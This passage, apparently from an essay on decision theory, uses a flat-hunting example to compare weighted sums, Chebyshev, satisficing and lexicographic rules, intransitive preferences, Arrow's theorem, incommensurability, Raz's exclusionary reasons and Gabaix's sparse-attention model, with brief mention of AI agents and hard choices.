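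The tutorial *Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) warns that the Chebyshev rule can return a dominated option. A flat with C's rent and a 30-minute commute would dominate C, but both would have a largest shortfall of €220, so the rule would treat them as equally good. Breaking ties with the weighted sum solves this. A reference level that depends on the menu causes more trouble. Suppose a flat with a 90-minute commute comes up for €850. The flat-hunter doesn't want it, but it lowers the best rent on the menu to €850. C's largest shortfall then rises to €370 while B's stays at €300, so the rule now picks B. She can avoid this by fixing the reference levels in advance.

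A defender of the weighted sum can reply that it is right to pass over C, because B is better for the chooser at her own exchange rate between the goals. The omission still matters to an analyst who doesn't know the chooser's weights and draws up a shortlist by trying many sets of them, because C will never appear on it.

If she does feel drawn to C, the straight-line scores may be the mistake. Suppose cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 20 is still worth €300 to her, but the first 15 minutes of the cut are worth €225 and the last 15 only €75. Then C beats B by €5 and A by €105 in an ordinary weighted sum. Multiplying scores also tends to favour balanced options, but taking logarithms turns this into a weighted sum with curved scores too. The Chebyshev rule can't be rewritten this way. While rent is C's largest shortfall, a slightly shorter commute doesn't improve C's score under that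 rule, though it always would in a sum. Without a tie-breaker, the rule therefore suits only someone who is indifferent to such an improvement, and I doubt that many flat-hunters are.

### Limits and fixed priorities

Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people often take the first option that is satisfactory on every goal, instead of looking for the best one. They divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and look at options one at a time. He later called this "satisficing." A flat-hunter who will accept anything up to 40 minutes and €1,400 takes A or C, whichever she views first. She doesn't need an exchange rate or have to see the whole market. If she finds nothing satisfactory, she lowers her standards.

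A threshold rule can also set a limit on one goal and maximise another. If she insists on a commute of at most 40 minutes and then wants the lowest rent, she rejects B and takes C.

Other people give one goal fixed priority. In a lexicographic order, they compare options on the most important goal first and look at the next goal only to break a tie, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. John Rawls ordered his principles of justice this way. Someone who puts the commute first takes flat A, so the choice among the same three flats depends on the rule used.

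| Rule | Flat chosen |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum at €10 a minute | B |
| Shortest commute, then lowest rent | A |
| At most 40 minutes, then lowest rent | C |
| Smallest largest shortfall | C |

A lexicographic preference is complete and transitive, but in 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no numerical function can represent it on a continuum. Suppose each flat with commute t and rent p had a number u(t, p), higher for flats she prefers. For every t, she prefers the flat at €1,000 to the flat at €1,400, so u(t, 1,000) is greater than u(t, 1,400), and some fraction of whole numbers, q(t), lies between them. If t is shorter than t′, she prefers even the expensive flat at t to the cheap one at t′. So q(t) > u(t, 1,400) > u(t′, 1,000) > q(t′), and every commute time has a different fraction. But one can number the fractions first, second, third and so on, which is impossible for all the points on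 a continuum. There are therefore too few fractions for the commute times, so u can't exist.

The proof requires that commutes can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If commutes come in whole minutes and rents range from €1,000 to €1,400, an exchange rate of €401 a minute reproduces the lexicographic order exactly. Under that order, she would have to pay up to €400 more a month to save a single minute, which few people who say their commute comes first would do. Most of them probably have a high exchange rate or a limit. On this menu, any rate above €13.33 a minute is enough to pick A.

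Limits and weights can also work together. Dellaert, Swait and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals’ Decisions in the Presence of Multiple Goals*, put both into one formula. The agent chooses i to

maximise Σᵢ δᵢ [w₃G₃(Xᵢ) + w₄G₄(Xᵢ)]

subject to G₁(Xᵢ) ≥ τ₁ and H₁(Xᵢ) ≥ d for the chosen option.

Xᵢ stands for the attributes of option i, and G₁, G₃ and G₄ measure how far those attributes fulfil three goals. The agent weighs the third and fourth goals against each other, with weights that add up to 1. The first goal only has to reach the threshold τ₁. H₁ is a requirement on an attribute itself, with its own threshold d. The δᵢ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and δᵢ is 0 for any option that misses a threshold. Unless there is a tie, at the maximum δ is 1 for the best remaining option and 0 for all the others.

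For the flats, let the first goal be a short commute, with a threshold of 33.3, the score for 40 minutes. Low rent and space are the goals to trade off, and H₁ is the length of the lease, which must be at least a year. If all three leases are long enough, only B drops out. A and C have the same space score, but A scores 0 on rent and C scores 45, so C has the higher total with any positive weight on rent. C also scores higher, by 47 points to 43, if she adds the commute back into the sum with the earlier weights of 0.43 and 0.57.

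Dellaert and colleagues note that other rules can replace the weighted sum in the formula. One such rule scores each option by whichever of two goals it fulfils better. For commute and rent, with no threshold, this rule gives A and B 100 points each and C only 50, which is nearly the reverse of the Chebyshev rule's ranking. Dellaert and colleagues call the agent's choice of a rule, with its weights and thresholds, a "goal choice strategy". They separate it from the "goal evaluation strategy", which determines how far each option fulfils a goal.

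In the framework's example of buying a home, the goal of financial security sets a maximum price. Wanting status or a good education for one's children sets a minimum price and rules out some neighbourhoods, and balancing work and family limits the commute. There may be no home that meets all these constraints. In that case, the framework lets people revise their goals or relax a constraint and then choose again.

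This suggests a reply to the objection that some goals act as limits. Limits rule out some options, and weights can still decide among the rest. She should also check that a limit is real. If she would take a 41-minute commute at €600, her 40-minute limit was only a rough substitute for an exchange rate between time and money.

A framework this flexible is hard to test on a single choice, because someone who takes C may have a limit of 40 minutes, curved scores, or a dislike of large shortfalls. Repeated choices provide more evidence. Dellaert and colleagues describe how Swait and others fitted a goal-based model to people's choices between hypothetical digital cameras, then used it to predict how another sample would choose between real ones. It predicted much better than a standard model that sorts people into classes with different preferences. This result is encouraging, but Dellaert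 and colleagues also say that the claimed benefits of such models are not yet firmly established.

### Goals that only rank the options

A person may know which of two flats is better on each goal but not how much the difference matters. She could then compare the flats in pairs and prefer whichever is better on more goals. This works badly for three flats like these.

| Flat | Commute | Monthly rent | Floor area |
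|---|---|---|---|
| F | 20 minutes | €1,300 | 60 m² |
| G | 30 minutes | €1,100 | 50 m² |
| H | 40 minutes | €1,200 | 70 m² |

F beats G on commute and space, G beats H on commute and rent, and H beats F on rent and space. Her preferences therefore form a circle, although she can easily rank the flats on any single goal. Condorcet discovered the same pattern among voters in 1785. Someone may be able to exploit such a circle by charging her for one exchange after another.

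May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that real people have such preferences, and that utility theory therefore can't describe them, even approximately, in many economic situations. According to Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time and on separate occasions. Partner x was the most intelligent, followed by y and then z. In beauty the order was y, z, x, and in wealth it was z, x, y. The students could not answer that they were indifferent.

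Seventeen of the 62 students, or 27%, preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. May's explanation was that they had chosen the partner who was better in two of the three respects. The direction of the circles supports this explanation, because all 17 went in the direction it predicts, while coin tosses would produce both directions about equally often. The 27% figure alone is weak evidence. Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are circles, so 62 students tossing coins would produce about 15 circular patterns.

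Other experiments of the 1950s seemed to contradict May. The sociologist Arnold Rose asked 74 students to judge which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the test two months later. He found 341 circles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90% of the first set did not recur. The rest involved crimes that the students had ranked close together, so he attributed those to indifference. Carelessness and forced choices probably do account for many circles, and May hadn't let people answer that they were indifferent either. But neither carelessness nor forced choices explain why May's circles all ran the same way.

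The economist Andreas Papandreou tested a probabilistic version of transitivity with 18 students and could not reject it in at least 704 of 810 cases. As Moscati points out, this doesn't contradict May, who tested a different axiom. The alternatives also differed. Papandreou's students compared bundles of tickets for two activities, such as three basketball tickets and one concert ticket against two of each. If only the numbers of the two kinds of ticket matter, no bundle can win by two criteria to one, so May's mechanism could not operate.

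The dispute has continued with choices between gambles. *Risky decision making*, a paper on violations of transitivity, notes that some evidence once taken for circular preferences could also come from people who switch between transitive preferences or make errors. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries that might produce circular preferences, and found that these could be the most common pattern even after considering such explanations. People can apparently have circular preferences when the reasons for choosing each option conflict strongly enough, but it is unclear how often this happens outside experiments.

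A person could avoid the circle by using a different rule. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in the early 1950s, limits what any such rule can achieve. It concerns voters, but Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes how May and others put criteria in their place. With at least two goals and three options, no procedure that starts only from each goal's ranking can meet all of these conditions:

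- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always yields a complete and transitive overall ranking.
- If one option is better than another on every goal, it ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how those two compare on each goal.
- No single goal settles every comparison in which it favours one option over the other.

Goals at the same level meet the last condition by definition, because a goal that violated it would have fixed priority over the rest. Someone with only rankings must therefore give up one of the other conditions. Majority comparison gives up transitivity. Borda counting, another voting method, awards points for places in each ranking and gives up the condition that a comparison of two options depends only on those two. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, F, G and H get six points each. Now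 add a flat with a 45-minute commute, a rent of €1,250 and 65 m². H dominates it, so she would never rent it, but adding it breaks the tie. First place now earns four points, and H gets nine points, G eight and F seven.

The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that the theorem applies to moral criteria. A voter could have had other preferences, but a criterion can rank given options in only one way, so a procedure doesn't need to work for every combination of rankings. This is a good point about one fixed menu, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants a rule for all the flats she might see, because future menus can produce almost any pattern of rankings. Other versions of the theorem cover a single set of rankings, but they use a condition that would require the flat-hunter to rank any two pairs of flats alike if the same goals favour the first flat in each pair. She would then have to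 treat a difference of one minute like a difference of an hour, and I can't see why she should.

Scores capture the size of differences, which rankings leave out, but Amartya Sen showed that scores alone aren't enough to escape the impossibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one must also be able to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Similarly, someone weighing several goals must know not only that C's commute is halfway between B's and A's in value, but also how an improvement in the commute compares with an improvement in the rent.

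Weights supply that comparison. In the main example, one point on the commute scale is worth €3 to her and one point on the rent scale is worth €4. The weighted sum only needs to compare differences in this way. A commute score of 50 doesn't have to be as good as a rent score of 50, and adding 20 points to every flat's commute score wouldn't change the ranking. The Chebyshev rule also needs a common starting point for the two scales, which its reference levels provide. Even verbal grades must be comparable to some degree, because combining "good" for the commute with "poor" for the rent makes sense only if the words mean the same on both scales.

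With her exchange rates, the circle disappears. Adding the cost of travel to each rent and subtracting the value of the space gives €550 for H, €600 for F and €650 for G, so she prefers H to F and F to G. Her ranking differs from the majority verdicts only in placing H above G. H costs €100 more than G and is ten minutes further out, which together amount to a loss of €200, but its extra 20 m² is worth €300 to her.

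Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. This objection is weaker when the goals belong to one person, because she can ask herself how much more rent she would pay for a shorter commute and check her answer against her choices. If she can't answer, the objection applies again.

### Options that resist comparison

Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He found neither course better, and it seems wrong to call them equally good. A less dramatic case is a flat-hunter who can say only that a minute off her commute is worth between €10 and €18, and thinks nothing would narrow the range further. The small-improvement argument uses the earlier point about a €10 rent cut and is meant to show that her preferences are incomplete. Let A+ be flat A at €1,390.

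1. She doesn't prefer A to B.
2. She doesn't prefer B to A.
3. She prefers A+ to A.
4. She doesn't prefer A+ to B.
5. If she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, she prefers A+ to B.

If she were indifferent between A and B, the third and fifth premises would imply that she prefers A+ to B, which contradicts the fourth. So she isn't indifferent, and by the first two premises she doesn't prefer either one. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. The third premise is safe because everyone likes a lower rent, and the fifth follows from transitivity, so a critic will probably question what she says about A and B. The critic might say that she prefers one of them and hasn't found out which. But we can easily imagine Sartre's student knowing exactly what would follow from each course and still finding neither better.

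The small-improvement argument leaves open how the two options are related. Ruth Chang argued in 2002 that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal, a relation she calls parity. For the flats, her argument would start with A at €2,000 a month, which is plainly worse than B, and lower A's rent by €10 at a time. A €10 change on a single goal surely can't make two comparable flats incomparable, so they are still comparable when A's rent reaches €1,400. By the small-improvement argument, neither is then better and they aren't equal, so they must be on a par. The weak point is the repetition of small steps, because the same reasoning would show that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

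John Broome had given a different diagnosis in 1997, holding that it is vague which option is better in such cases. His argument also considers a gradual change, such as A's rent falling from a level at which B is clearly better to one at which A is. Between these levels is a zone where neither flat is clearly better, and the zone seems to have blurred edges. Suppose that "A is better" and "B is better" were both simply false inside the zone. Near its lower edge, there would then be rents at which "B is better" is still false but "A is better" is no longer quite false. Broome's principle implies that A would be better at those rents, because the case for A is stronger than the case for B. The edge would then be sharp rather than blurred, so he concluded that the zone is vague throughout.

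If he is right, the first two premises, read as claims about which flat is better, are neither true nor false, so the small-improvement argument can't rely on them. Critics reject his principle, and his case does seem to depend on it too heavily. The case for calling A better may be stronger than the case for calling B better, even if A isn't better.

The flat-hunter can make progress without settling this dispute. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) adopts Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, on which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one to the other. Often this is because more than one way of weighting the goals is permissible. The flat-hunter can then use all her admissible weights, here every rate from €10 to €18 a minute, and prefer one flat to another only if it ranks higher at every rate. On Broome's view, each rate would be one way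 of making a vague comparison precise.

The 30 minutes that A saves her over B are worth €300 to her at the lowest rate and €540 at the highest, and A costs €400 more. She therefore prefers A at some rates and B at others, and this is still true when A's rent falls to €1,390. She prefers A at every rate only if its rent is below €1,300, and B at every rate only if A's rent is above €1,540.

She still has to decide how to use the set of rates, and whether she keeps flat C as an option depends on that decision. If she rejects a flat only when some other flat beats it at every admissible rate, she keeps C, because it beats A at €10 a minute and B at €18. If she rejects every flat that isn't best at any admissible rate, she rejects C, because it is never the best of the three. This stricter test seems right if she thinks of each rate as a complete point of view from which she could reasonably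 choose, since she wouldn't choose C from any of them. But if she wants balance for its own sake, she has a reason to keep C that a set of constant exchange rates leaves out.

Wang argues that AI agents built on multi-objective optimisation can't identify incommensurable options, because a weighted sum always gives a preference or a tie, and a list of undominated options doesn't show which of them the agent would prefer, find equal or be unable to compare. Wang proposes, but does not test, giving such an agent several sets of weights and letting it treat a choice as hard when those sets rank the options differently.

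Sometimes the available options make the disagreement harmless. Suppose flat D, which has B's commute and 20 m² more space for €150 more rent, is also available, and that each square metre is worth exactly €15 to her. D then beats B whatever a minute is worth. It beats C if a minute is worth less than €24.67, and A if a minute is worth less than €18.33. She can take D without deciding between A and B.

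## What it means to give a goal zero weight

The flat-hunter could take D without deciding what a minute of commuting is worth to her. People often simplify a choice more drastically by giving a goal zero weight, which means treating it as making no difference in that decision. She gave space a swing weight of 0 when she compared A, B and C, but that doesn't show whether she wants a large flat.

### Five reasons for a zero

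| Reason for the zero | Example | What would make the goal count |
|---|---|---|
| She does not hold the goal | She has no wish to live near bars | A change in what she wants |
| The options do not differ on it | A, B and C all have 55 m² | A flat of another size |
| The options differ too little to change the choice | Their sizes range from 53 to 57 m² | A wider range, or a closer contest on commute and rent |
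| No option can advance it, or every option fully meets it | She would like to see her sister every day, but her sister lives 600 km away; she wants room for one bicycle, and every flat has it | A flat in her sister's city; a flat with no room for a bicycle |
| She holds it and it would matter, but she leaves it out | She forgets about space when D is on the menu, or has promised not to consider the rent | A reminder, or release from the promise |

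A goal gets the same score for every flat if no flat can advance it or if every flat fully meets it. The flats may still differ on the attribute the goal depends on. One may be 2 km nearer to her sister's city or have a storeroom twice the size of another's, but neither difference changes how well the flat meets her goals. Dellaert and colleagues similarly allow a goal to be inactive because it is irrelevant to the decision or because the available options can't attain it.

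Someone who chooses a flat by adding up weighted scores can end up with a worse one by her own standards only if she leaves out a goal that would have mattered. But she has to know whether a goal would matter before she stops looking at it.

### When all options score equally

Suppose every option has the same score c on goal k. The difference between the totals of any two options x and y is then

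V(x) − V(y) = wₖ(c − c) + Σᵢ≠ₖ wᵢ[vᵢ(xᵢ) − vᵢ(yᵢ)]

If all options score the same on a goal, dropping it lowers every total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same whatever the goal's weight wₖ. Rescaling the other weights to add up to 1 doesn't change the ranking either. For example, on the scale from 30 to 80 m², space had a weight of 0.52 and A, B and C each scored 50 on it, so leaving it out takes about 26 points off each total.

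The proof depends on adding up the scores. The flat-hunter who works from home if she has room for a desk chose differently when both flats were small than when both were large. In each case the two flats were the same size as each other, yet she would have made the wrong choice if she had ignored their size.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, treat this problem more generally. In their model, an agent's preferences depend on the salient properties of the options, those the agent takes into account in a given context. Under one of their axioms, the preference between two options stays the same when a property that neither has becomes salient. A stronger axiom extends this to properties that both options have. Dietrich and List generally defend only the weaker axiom, because the effect of one property may depend on which others are salient. The stronger axiom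 requires a separable ranking of combinations of properties, in which adding the same property to two combinations never changes their order. The flat-hunter with the desk violates the stronger axiom, since room for a desk changes her choice even when both flats have it.

The Chebyshev rule, which picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest, can fail in a different way. Suppose the flat-hunter in the main example uses this rule and sets her reference level for space at 80 m². Each flat is then 25 m² too small, a shortfall she values at €375. This is the largest shortfall for both B and C, so they tie, ahead of A, whose largest shortfall is €400. If she leaves out space, C wins outright.

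### When the options differ a little

Under a weighted sum, she can also ignore a goal on which the options differ, if the difference is small enough. Let L be the winner's smallest lead over any rival on the other goals, and let R be the value of the omitted goal's whole range. In the worst case, the winner is at the bottom of that range and its closest rival is at the top. For the winner x and any rival y, therefore,

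V(x) − V(y) ≥ L − R

If R is smaller than L, the winner stays the winner.

On commute and rent, B leads C by €70 and A by €100. A square metre is worth €15 to her, so size can change which flat wins only if the flats differ by more than about 4.7 m². If they differ by at most 4 m², the extra space is worth at most €60 and B still wins by at least €10. If C is 5 m² larger than B, the extra space is worth €75 and C wins by €5.

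If the flats fail this test, ignoring space may still lead to the right choice. For example, if B is the largest of the three, counting space only increases its lead. But she has to look at the actual sizes to find out, whereas if the flats pass, she needn't know which is larger. She still needs an upper limit on what space is worth to her, because a range of 4 m² is safe to ignore only if she values a square metre at less than €17.50.

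The test also covers only first place. C leads A by €30, so if A is 4 m² larger than C, A moves ahead by €30. The order of A and C matters if someone else rents B first. To be sure of the whole ranking, she would have to compare R with the smallest gap between consecutive places in the ranking, which is €30, or 2 m².

Several small omissions can add up. Suppose she also cares about daylight, quiet and having a lift, and the whole range of each is worth €30 to her. She can safely ignore any one of them, because €30 is less than B's €70 lead over C. But all three together are worth €90, so if C has the full advantage on each, it beats B by €20. To be safe to ignore, the omitted ranges must be worth less in total than the lead. She can check this by subtracting each range from the lead as she drops it. After daylight and quiet, €10 is left, which is too little to cover the lift. Such advantages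 often come together, since a renovated building is likely to have better windows as well as a lift.

Adding an option can make it unsafe to ignore a goal that was safe to ignore before. If flat D becomes available and she still ignores space, B dominates D, because D has the same commute and costs €150 more. She therefore takes B and ends up €150 a month worse off than with D. She could have caught this by running the test, because space now has a range worth €300 and B's lead is only €70. But she can't run it if she stopped recording sizes after seeing A, B and C. She should at least check whether each new flat falls outside the old range on any goal she ignores.

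### Goals that an agent must not count

Sometimes an agent leaves out a goal on purpose, knowing that counting it would change the decision. Suppose a judge has to rule on a claim against an old friend, and no colleague can take the case. She values the friendship as much as ever, and ruling against him may end it, but she must not let this affect her decision.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of such cases in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). The evidence gives the judge a first-order reason, which favours or opposes an act. Her office also gives her what Raz called an exclusionary reason, a second-order reason not to act for certain other reasons.

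In Raz's example, Colin has promised his wife to consider only their son's interests when deciding on his education. If Colin sends the boy to a private school, he can't afford to leave his job to write a book. Kiesewetter (2024), in *Exclusionary Reasons and the Balancing View of Ought*, supposes that Colin's reasons overall favour a state school, but only because of the book. The promise excludes the book, and the remaining reasons favour the private school. On Kiesewetter's reading, Raz held that Colin ought to choose the private school, even though he has more reason overall to choose the state school.

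The promise doesn't make the book worthless to Colin. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) discusses a parent who has promised to ignore the fees and the commute when choosing a school. If the best school for the child is expensive and far away, the parent still feels a conflict after choosing it. If the best school is cheap and nearby, the parent is lucky. Neither the conflict nor the luck would make sense if the promise had cancelled the parent's reasons for wanting low fees and a short journey.

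Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* compares this with what the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls bracketing. Someone playing tennis against a friend ignores the friend's feelings when deciding whether to hit a winning shot. Scanlon writes that the player's concern for those feelings is not "eliminated or even diminished", and Adams adds that they still matter to how the player behaves during the game.

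### Zero, a small weight or a rule

Suppose the flat-hunter's parents pay her rent, and she has promised them not to let the rent affect her choice. She cares about their money as much as her own, so B is still better than A by €100 when all her goals count. But she excludes the rent, and the flats are equal in space, so she chooses A for its better commute.

Her choice of A doesn't show whether she gave rent zero weight or only a small one. At a tenth of its usual weight, the €400 difference in rent would count as €40 against a commute advantage of €300, so she would still take A. The two weights lead to different choices if one flat is three minutes nearer to her work than the other and costs €350 more. With the small weight, the extra rent counts as €35 and the shorter commute as €30, so she takes the cheaper flat. If she keeps her promise and gives rent no weight, she takes the nearer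 one.

Even a very small weight can also break a tie. If the evidence before the judge is evenly balanced, any positive weight on friendship would decide the case for her friend. She must instead use the rule on who bears the burden of proof. Adams similarly argues that a teacher's liking for a student, however strong, can't justify raising the student's mark even a little. Adams does allow that exclusion may come in degrees, and a partly excluded reason would be hard to tell from one with a lower weight.

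Excluding a goal from both sides of a decision selects the same option as giving it a weight of 0. But some exclusions apply to one side only. In another of Heuer's examples, someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and a neighbour then invites her to a delicious brunch. She may not break the promise for the sake of the brunch, but she may keep it because she enjoys her friend's company. If she gave enjoyment a weight of 0, it would no longer count on either side. An exclusionary reason is therefore better described as a rule about which reasons may count for or against which acts.

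### Objections to exclusionary reasons

Critics disagree about what such a rule forbids. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, distinguishes three things it might forbid: thinking about a consideration, acting on it, and letting it help justify the act. Raz meant to forbid acting on it. He saw no reason to stop people going through the excluded arguments for amusement, as long as they didn't act on them. So the judge may think about her friend throughout the hearing.

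Adams objects that the rule should apply to acts rather than motives. If I promise to collect you from the airport, I have to be there, whatever my motives. People also can't choose their motives the way they choose their acts. The philosopher Daniel Whiting turned this into an argument against second-order reasons in general. Suppose Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to meet Dave there, and she acts for that reason because someone rewards creditable behaviour. Acting for a good reason normally earns credit, but Kelly seems to deserve none. Whiting concludes that she isn't acting on the promise, and that nobody can act for one reason on the basis of another.

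Sekine (2026), in *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons*, replies that the claim about credit is plausible only if acting for the right reason already involves a second-order reason. If so, Whiting's argument relies on the kind of reason it is meant to rule out. Exclusion is also less demanding than Kelly's case suggests, because it only requires people not to act on something. The flat-hunter could keep her promise without having to control her motives by asking a friend to black out the rents before she reads the listings.

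Adams proposes instead that exclusion affects what can justify an act. American courts exclude some evidence that the police obtained by violating a defendant's rights. An illegally obtained confession may be reliable, but it can't count towards a guilty verdict. Adams distinguishes this from undercutting, where a change in the facts removes the reason. If someone puts something rotten in a hamburger, its taste is no longer a reason for anyone to eat it. If Kelly is a vegetarian, the burger is still tasty, and her companion may eat it for that reason.

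This account has its own problem case, a driver who sees an injured animal on a motorway where stopping is illegal. The law might give her a stronger reason to drive on, but it is hard to see how it could stop the animal's suffering from counting at all. Moore objected in 1989 that people have no such sovereignty over morality. Adams replies that morality leaves much for people to settle, such as what a teacher's role involves or which side of the road to drive on, and that settling these things includes deciding which reasons count. That seems right about marking essays but is less convincing about the animal, which suffers just as much whatever kind of decision the driver thinks she is making.

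Other critics think that ordinary first-order reasons can explain most of what exclusionary reasons are meant to explain. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* defends this view of moral reasons, using relations such as outweighing and disabling. A reason is disabled when some circumstance stops it from being a reason at all. If a judge's duty to be impartial merely outweighed friendship, a strong enough friendship could override the duty, and most people would not accept that in a court. If her office disabled friendship as a reason, friendship could not override the duty or even break a tie, but her conflict would be harder to explain. Adams describes a judge who regrets having to impose a minimum sentence that is too harsh for the case. Her regret makes sense because the reasons for leniency are still good ones.

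Kiesewetter examines the principle that people ought to do what they have most reason to do, which is false if Raz is right about Colin. The obvious repair is to weigh only the reasons that nothing excludes, giving the others zero weight. Kiesewetter finds this circular as an explanation of "ought". An exclusionary reason excludes others only if nothing defeats it, so the repair already relies on an account of defeat, and strength alone can't explain the kind of defeat Raz had in mind. Kiesewetter instead asks whether an agent can obey the exclusionary reason and still do what the excluded one favours. Colin, for example, might choose the state school for some reason other than his book. Kiesewetter argues that the principle survives where this is possible. Where it isn't, he denies that there can be an undefeated exclusionary reason against acting on whatever tips the balance.

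Heuer avoids the conflict by reading Raz as making two separate demands. Colin ought to conform to the balance of all his reasons, and he ought not to be guided by the excluded ones. The flat-hunter can use the rule without a theory of "ought", by writing down which goals her promise excludes before she scores any flats.

According to *Authority, Excluded Reasons and Moral Conflict*, Raz held that a reason can never defeat the exclusionary reason that excludes it, however weighty it is. The paper rejects this and argues that weighty excluded reasons can defeat an authority's directive. Promises seem to work similarly. If the nearest flat cost €5,000 a month and her parents would have to sell their house to pay for it, she should surely break her promise. A defender of exclusion can reply that the promise never covered such rents. Adams likewise holds that exclusion has limits, so that a starving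 vegetarian may choose the tastiest food available even if it is meat. Whether exclusion can be defeated or only has limits, she may consider an extreme rent, but excluding rent still differs from giving it a small weight. A small weight would affect her choice between two similar flats at ordinary rents, which her promise still requires her to ignore.

### Ignoring a goal or abandoning it

Someone who ignores space and someone who no longer wants it will both choose flat B from A, B, C and D. In Dietrich and List's model, an agent has a lasting ranking of combinations of properties, and the context determines which properties are salient. An ignored goal keeps its place in that ranking and can affect choices again when the context changes, whereas an agent who abandons a goal changes the ranking itself. Dellaert and colleagues give the example of someone who normally wants to avoid gaining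 weight, but considers only taste when buying dessert for one special evening. One would have to see what he buys the next day to find out whether he has abandoned that goal.

A similar test can separate the flat-hunter's possible reasons for taking B. Someone could show her the floor plans and ask her to choose again. If she switches to D, she had overlooked space. If she stays with B, she may not want the space, or she may want it but be leaving it out on purpose. To find out which, someone could offer her two flats that differ only in size, in a situation where her reason for leaving space out doesn't apply. If she still wants space, she will pick the larger flat. If she is indifferent, she has probably abandoned the goal, at least for sizes in that range.

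The same test works for the rent. Once her parents stop paying and release her from the promise, she can choose between two flats that differ only in rent. If she takes the cheaper one, she probably wanted a low rent all along. Checking whether she now prefers B to A would be less informative, because if she kept A, she might have come to value a short commute more.

Feelings provide weaker evidence. Like Heuer's lucky parent, she might be pleased to learn that the flat she chose was also the cheapest, and her pleasure would suggest that she still cares about rent. But people can also feel regret or relief out of habit, or claim to feel it out of politeness.

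Even repeated choices can be hard to interpret. Dietrich and List describe someone who has suffered from gallstones and now chooses food for his health, ignoring the rich taste he used to care about. They treat this as a change in which properties are salient to him. If he returns to rich food when his doctor says it is safe, they are probably right. If he never does, he may have abandoned the goal, or he may not yet have encountered a context that would revive it. To tell which, one has to specify in advance which contexts should make taste matter to him again. Otherwise, if his old preference doesn't return, one can always say that the right context hasn't occurred.

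## What ignoring goals saves and what it costs

Ignoring a goal saves an agent the work of finding out how well each option serves it. The flat-hunter can check a flat's rent in a second, but she has to visit the flat, perhaps twice, to learn how much sun it gets. Whether she should bother depends on how much worse her choice is likely to be if she doesn't.

### Attention as a cost

In 2014 the economist Xavier Gabaix turned this comparison into a formula. His paper *A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* describes an agent who first decides what to pay attention to and then makes the best choice given what she has noticed. The model is "sparse" because the agent ignores most considerations.

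In the simplest version, the agent picks a number a. The ideal number is Σ bᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is how far the i-th consideration departs from its usual level and bᵢ is how much a should change for each unit of that departure. Her loss from picking a is ½(a − Σ bᵢxᵢ)². She replaces each xᵢ with mᵢxᵢ, where mᵢ is her attention to that consideration, from 0 to 1. She assumes the usual level when mᵢ is 0 and sees the true level when it is 1. If the considerations vary independently, each with a standard deviation σᵢ, she proceeds in two steps.

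1. She chooses her attention to minimise Σ [½(1 − mᵢ)²bᵢ²σᵢ² + κmᵢ]. The first term is the loss she can expect from inattention, and κ is the cost of full attention to one consideration. The solution is mᵢ = max(1 − κ/(bᵢ²σᵢ²), 0).
2. She picks a = Σ mᵢbᵢxᵢ, as if her simplified picture were true.

Suppose landlords ask for bids, and a is the difference between the flat-hunter's offer for a flat and her usual offer. She would add €10 for each minute cut from her usual commute, €15 for each extra square metre and €30 for each extra hour of sun a day. The standard deviations among flats are 10 minutes, 10 m² and one hour, so the typical effects on her offer are €100, €150 and €30. Let κ be 2,500. The third column below shows the attention given by the formula, and the last two columns show the results for a different kind of attention cost.

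| Consideration | Typical effect on her offer | Linear cost κm | Fixed cost κ for any attention | Quadratic cost κm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | €100 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Space | €150 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Sun | €30 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

With a linear cost, she gives sun exactly zero attention, because the first bit of attention would reduce her expected loss at a rate of 30² = 900 but add to the cost at a rate of 2,500. She ignores anything whose typical effect is no more than the square root of κ, which is €50 here.

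Now she sees a flat with a commute 12 minutes shorter than usual, 6 m² more space and two more hours of sun. With full attention, she would offer €120 + €90 + €60 = €270 more than usual. With her limited attention, she ignores the sun and offers €90 + €80 = €170 more, so she may lose the flat to someone who takes the sun into account.

A fixed cost makes attention jump from 0 to 1 once a consideration is important enough. A quadratic cost never produces zero attention, because the marginal cost of attention starts at zero. Gabaix shows that, among costs of the form κmᵅ, only the linear one gives both exact zeros and attention that changes without jumps. This makes the linear cost convenient for theorists, but it isn't evidence that people's attention works that way.

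She decides how much attention to give a consideration before she sees the flat, so her attention also depends on how much that consideration usually varies. She would therefore ignore the sun even in a flat with five extra hours of it, worth €150 to her. Unlike the earlier test for harmless omission, which guards against the worst case, this rule allows an occasional large error in order to do better on average.

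Gabaix's full formula also accounts for correlations. Suppose sun, quiet and a lift each have a typical effect of €30 and always come together. Attention to any one of them then reduces the expected loss at a rate of 3 × 900 = 2,700, just over the cost of 2,500, so she should give them a little attention. But Gabaix also lets the agent treat most correlations as zero. If she does that, she will ignore all three.

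The first step may be harder than the problem it is meant to simplify. To decide that sun isn't worth checking, she has to know how much it varies and how much it matters, and likewise for everything else she might ignore. Gabaix suggests that the first step is fast and largely unconscious, and determines "what comes to mind", while the second is deliberate. This is plausible, but the formula then describes how unconscious selection would work at its best. He acknowledges that no experiment has established the exact relation between importance and attention.

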